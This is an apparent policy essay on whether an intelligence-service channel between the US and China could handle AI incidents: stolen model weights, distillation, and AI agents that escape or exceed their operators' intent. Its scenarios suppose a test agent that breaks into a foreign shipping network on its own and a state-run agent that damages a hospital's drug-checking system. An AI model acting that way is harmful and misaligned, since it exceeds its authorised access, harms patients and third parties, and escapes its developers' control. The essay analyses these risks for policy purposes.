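When an AI agent breaks into a stranger's network by accident, neither its developer nor the developer's government gains anything, and both would like the agent to stop. The developer can share records of when the agent was running and which computers it reached without exposing a spy, and the victim can compare them with traces on its own network. A false story would also be fairly hard to maintain, because the developer's engineers, its managers and often an outside testing company would all know what happened.

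But the developer can keep quiet instead of lying. If the victims of Anthropic's models really had noticed nothing, Anthropic could have said nothing and probably would not have been found out. It disclosed the break-ins without any contact from a foreign spy service. The company began looking through its records only because OpenAI had confessed, and a direct channel to Beijing would not have made it look sooner.

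Governments could also use accidents as an excuse. If a service's agent is caught in a foreign ministry's network, the service can claim that the agent got there by itself, and every real escape makes that claim more believable. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing has warned of the opposite mistake, that people could misread malfunctioning AI systems as deliberate attacks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. An innocent developer can answer such a suspicion by showing the victim its test records, though it may have to reveal some commercial secrets. A guilty service would have to forge records that match traces it can't fully see.

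#### Why state hackers are a harder case

The MSS would have no reason to help the Americans stop an operation that it had ordered. In 2025 Anthropic didn't need the MSS's help, because the hackers were using Anthropic's model and the company could ban their accounts. Anthropic could not have cut off hackers running a freely available model on their own computers.

A message might still be worthwhile if the agent had gone further than its operators intended. Suppose the MSS sends an agent to copy documents from an American hospital chain, and the agent damages the system nurses use to check which drugs to give. The MSS might not know, because people would be checking on the agent only a few times per campaign. It would then learn something new from an American warning, as Vladimir Putin may have from the warnings about the parcels, and it would have good reasons not to want patients to die.

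#### Why stolen weights fit worst

Stolen model weights are harder to account for than a missing person because they can be copied. When the CIA told the KGB that a missing major was alive and in another country, the KGB could stop looking for him. But a Chinese official who deleted stolen weights in front of an American witness could prove only that one copy was gone. To be sure there were no others, the Americans would have to search every disk in China that might hold one, and probably some outside China.

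By the honesty formula, a thief would also have a strong incentive to keep the weights, because a leading model would be worth far more to it than years of polite contact with the CIA, and the chance of exposure would be small. The MSS might itself be the thief. Even if it weren't, it could find the stolen model very useful, so the obvious request, asking it to seize the servers, might give it the weights.

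#### Why distillation is mostly a different argument

The two governments disagree about both the facts of distillation and the rules that apply to it. Better evidence could in principle settle the factual question, but it wouldn't persuade Beijing that breaking a company's terms of use is theft.

A secret channel would also add little, because American agencies have already published names and methods, and the companies can block suspicious accounts without anyone's permission. The CIA could perhaps tell the MSS which Chinese officials knew about the distillation, but that might reveal how the Americans had found out and would most likely lead to a search for the leak.

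### Stolen weights: the first 72 hours

Suppose a security team at an American AI laboratory finds that somebody has copied the weights of its newest, unreleased model. The laboratory's records show that the files went to a rented server in a third country. American intelligence soon traces them to a data centre in China.

By then, the thief has had plenty of time to copy the model. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up a terabyte. A connection of one gigabit per second carries 125 million bytes each second, so copying the model takes 8,000 seconds, or about two and a quarter hours. In 72 hours, a single connection could produce 32 copies, one after another. Copying between disks in the same room would be faster.

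On the first day, the company has to find out whether the thief got everything and whether he is still inside its network, and decide whom to tell. Companies don't always tell the government. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023, and that OpenAI did not inform the FBI because it believed he was a private individual. If this company does call the FBI, it should report which model is missing, what the model can do, whether it had finished safety testing, and which addresses the files went to. It will probably know nothing about the last step of the files' route to China.

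That gap matters on the second day, when officials in Washington discuss what to say. The company can safely share the address of the rented server, but that points to a third country. The evidence that leads to China comes from American spying, so the CIA would have to choose between risking its source and sending a complaint that China could easily dismiss.

The CIA could ask whether the MSS knows anything about the theft. It could name the data centre and ask for the servers to be switched off, but if the MSS was responsible, this would warn it to move the files. Or the CIA could threaten consequences if anybody uses the stolen model.

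| Reply from the MSS | What it might mean | What Washington gets |
|---|---|---|
| It knows nothing about any theft | Innocence, ignorance or guilt | Almost nothing |
| It needs to see the evidence first | It wants to investigate, or to find the American source | A choice between dropping the complaint and exposing the source |
| Criminals did it, and the police have arrested them | The truth, or a cover story | Perhaps some thieves in prison, but the MSS may now have the model |
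| Somebody has deleted the files | An admission, with a promise that nobody can check | Some idea of who was responsible |
| The United States should reconsider its chip restrictions | A tacit admission, or a routine complaint | A hint about motive |
| It will make sure that nobody connects the model to the internet | It shares the worry about an accident | A real reduction in risk, if it is true |

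Only the last reply would make anybody much safer, and the CIA is more likely to get that reply if it doesn't start by demanding the weights. The CIA could say that the model is unfinished, that its developers haven't yet tested whether it stays within its instructions, and that an accident could hurt China first. It could add that the United States would hold China responsible if the model turned up in an attack or in the hands of criminals. The MSS could act on this message without admitting anything to the CIA. A service that has stolen a powerful model also has its own reasons to keep it from everyone else.

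This would be a modest and uncertain result. The MSS might think the Americans were inventing dangers to stop it from using the files. The warning would also confirm that they were genuine and important.

By the third day, the more useful work would be happening in the United States. The company would be removing the intruder and warning other laboratories about how the break-in happened. It would also have to prepare for trouble with its other models, because someone with a model's weights can study it in private and may find weaknesses that related models share. Officials would be discussing sanctions and criminal charges. If the company is publicly traded, it would have to decide how soon to tell investors, and once it told them, a secret conversation would lose most of its advantage.

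### An escaped agent: the same three days

Now suppose the same security team finds on the same Monday that one of its test agents spent the weekend inside a Chinese shipping company's network.

If the agent was running on the laboratory's own computers, the team can stop it before anyone calls Beijing. But the agent may have changed passwords, created accounts or left programs behind on the shipping company's systems. The Americans can tell the Chinese most of what they need to know: when the agent got in, which machines it reached, what it changed and which accounts to close. This fits on a page or two, and the shipping company's technicians can check it within hours.

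Nearly every plausible reply would leave the Americans better off than if they had said nothing. If the Chinese thank them and close the accounts, the incident is over. If the Chinese ask for more records, they are probably checking whether the story is true, and the laboratory can help. The Chinese might publish the warning to embarrass Washington, but they would still have heard about the break-in from the Americans before finding it themselves and drawing their own conclusions. The worst reply would be a flat refusal to believe the story, but even then the technical details would help the shipping company.

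The CIA would be an odd choice to deliver this message. Chinese officials would want to know above all whether American intelligence had sent the agent, and they would expect it to deny this whether or not it had. The same facts would look more innocent coming from a computer emergency team or the laboratory itself. The CIA's denial might help later, if the MSS had seen the technical evidence and still suspected a cover story.

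### Farewell: an answer to technology theft

The United States has had to respond to large-scale technology theft by a rival service before. In the spring of 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom the French called Farewell, began giving French counterintelligence documents about Soviet theft of Western technology. He worked for the KGB's Directorate T, which stole technology abroad through a branch called Line X. According to *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024), Vetrov handed over about 4,000 pages and identified 250 Line X officers. An analysis of the documents concluded that Line X had obtained 66 to 75% of what it was asked to get.

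President François Mitterrand told President Reagan about the documents in July 1981. The CIA's director, William Casey, had to find a response, and the usual suggestion was to expel the thieves. In January 1982 Gus Weiss, who worked on technology at the National Security Council, proposed instead that the Americans alter the items on the KGB's shopping list, which Vetrov had supplied, and let the KGB obtain them. Reagan approved the plan.

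With help from American companies, the CIA supplied computer chips that would pass inspection and fail later, defective turbines, and a space shuttle design that NASA had rejected. The plan would work even if the Soviets noticed, because they would then have to distrust everything they had stolen.

The best-known story about the operation is also the most doubtful. Thomas Reed, who worked for Reagan's National Security Council, wrote that altered control software caused a huge explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. Oleson repeats the story but notes that the historian Thomas Rid found no press reports from 1982 that confirm it, that a former KGB official denies it, and that the American government has never released evidence for it.

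France did expel 47 Soviet officials, other countries expelled about 150 more Line X officers, and the KGB hurriedly recalled another 200. The head of French counterintelligence planned to publish the story in Le Monde to tell the Russians that they could no longer spy in France with impunity, but French television reported it first.

Oleson mentions no private complaint to the KGB in describing the American decision. The two services probably had no standing channel yet, and a complaint in early 1982 would have made little sense anyway, because it would have revealed that the KGB had a traitor in Directorate T. A CIA objection also would not have made the KGB give up a programme that met most of its targets. There is no known sign that the Americans raised the thefts in a Gavrilov meeting even after the expulsions, when Vetrov was beyond help.

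A political envoy and two presidents produced the 2015 agreement on commercial hacking, the closest thing to a negotiated response to technology theft. So there is no known case of rival intelligence services using their own channel to stop such theft.

Something like Weiss's idea may already be back in use. According to Defense One, the American agencies recommended in September 2026 that AI companies, among other steps, "deploy targeted response changes", which seems to mean giving suspected distillers different answers from other users. A developer that couldn't trust the answers would have to check them, which would reduce the savings that make distillation attractive.

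Sabotage makes later warnings less credible. If American companies had been feeding false answers to Chinese developers for a year, the MSS would have good reason to treat a warning about a dangerous stolen model as another deception. Sabotage also caused trouble with an ally in the 1980s. When Weiss told the French about the operation, they thought it reckless and blamed the CIA for exposing their source.

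### Who should carry the message

A service-to-service channel would be most valuable if a state's own AI agent were doing damage the state hadn't intended. In the case of the MSS agent in the hospital chain, a Chinese computer emergency team couldn't order the MSS to stop the agent and might not dare to ask, and a diplomat would have to deny that the agent existed. The MSS could stop it by instructing its own staff, and the head of the service could tell China's leaders what had happened before they heard an American accusation on the news.

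Secrecy would help both sides. The MSS could end the operation without publicly admitting to it, and the White House could accept that without looking weak. The CIA could also share a little more evidence than it would give to a ministry whose staff it didn't know, if it trusted the MSS to care more about ending the emergency than about finding the source.

Speed is a less certain advantage. A line like the Gavrilov telephone could put an American question in front of the right Chinese official within minutes, but he might not be allowed to answer it. Chinese officials have left urgent American calls unanswered before, and an intelligence officer who admits, without permission, to an operation risks more than a diplomat who declines to comment.

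Technical agencies and diplomats are better suited to most of the other disputes. The facts about an escaped AI agent first appear in a company's records, and a computer emergency team can send them in a form that the victim can use at once. The team doesn't have to persuade anyone that it is not a spy service. Its staff can rehearse with their counterparts, publish their telephone number and talk to the companies every week, which the CIA is poorly suited to do. Some emergency teams, including Russia's, have ties to intelligence services, but the information in these messages is mostly harmless to share.

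Trade ministries and diplomats are already arguing about distillation, and they are the ones who could agree on matters such as which uses of another company's model each government will allow. Police and prosecutors dealt with Ding without help from the MSS because he was in California. If he had been in China, they would have needed the Chinese government to arrest him, and a link between spy services would not have made it willing to do so.

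Chinese specialists seem to want a line for communicating about AI incidents, though not specifically one between spies. Xiao thinks a sweeping agreement is unrealistic and favours narrow arrangements, including ways to communicate about such incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also supports incident reporting and crisis communication, but says China would not accept being "folded passively" into procedures that the Americans had defined alone. China could easily suspect that a secret channel run by the CIA was such a procedure. Either government would also struggle to convince its own AI companies that reporting an accident was safe if the report went straight to the other side's intelligence service.

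The two routes could support each other in a few cases. The emergency teams would first exchange addresses and instructions. If the Chinese technicians accepted the records but their government still believed that an American service had sent the agent, the CIA and the MSS could discuss that one question, using evidence that neither had supplied.
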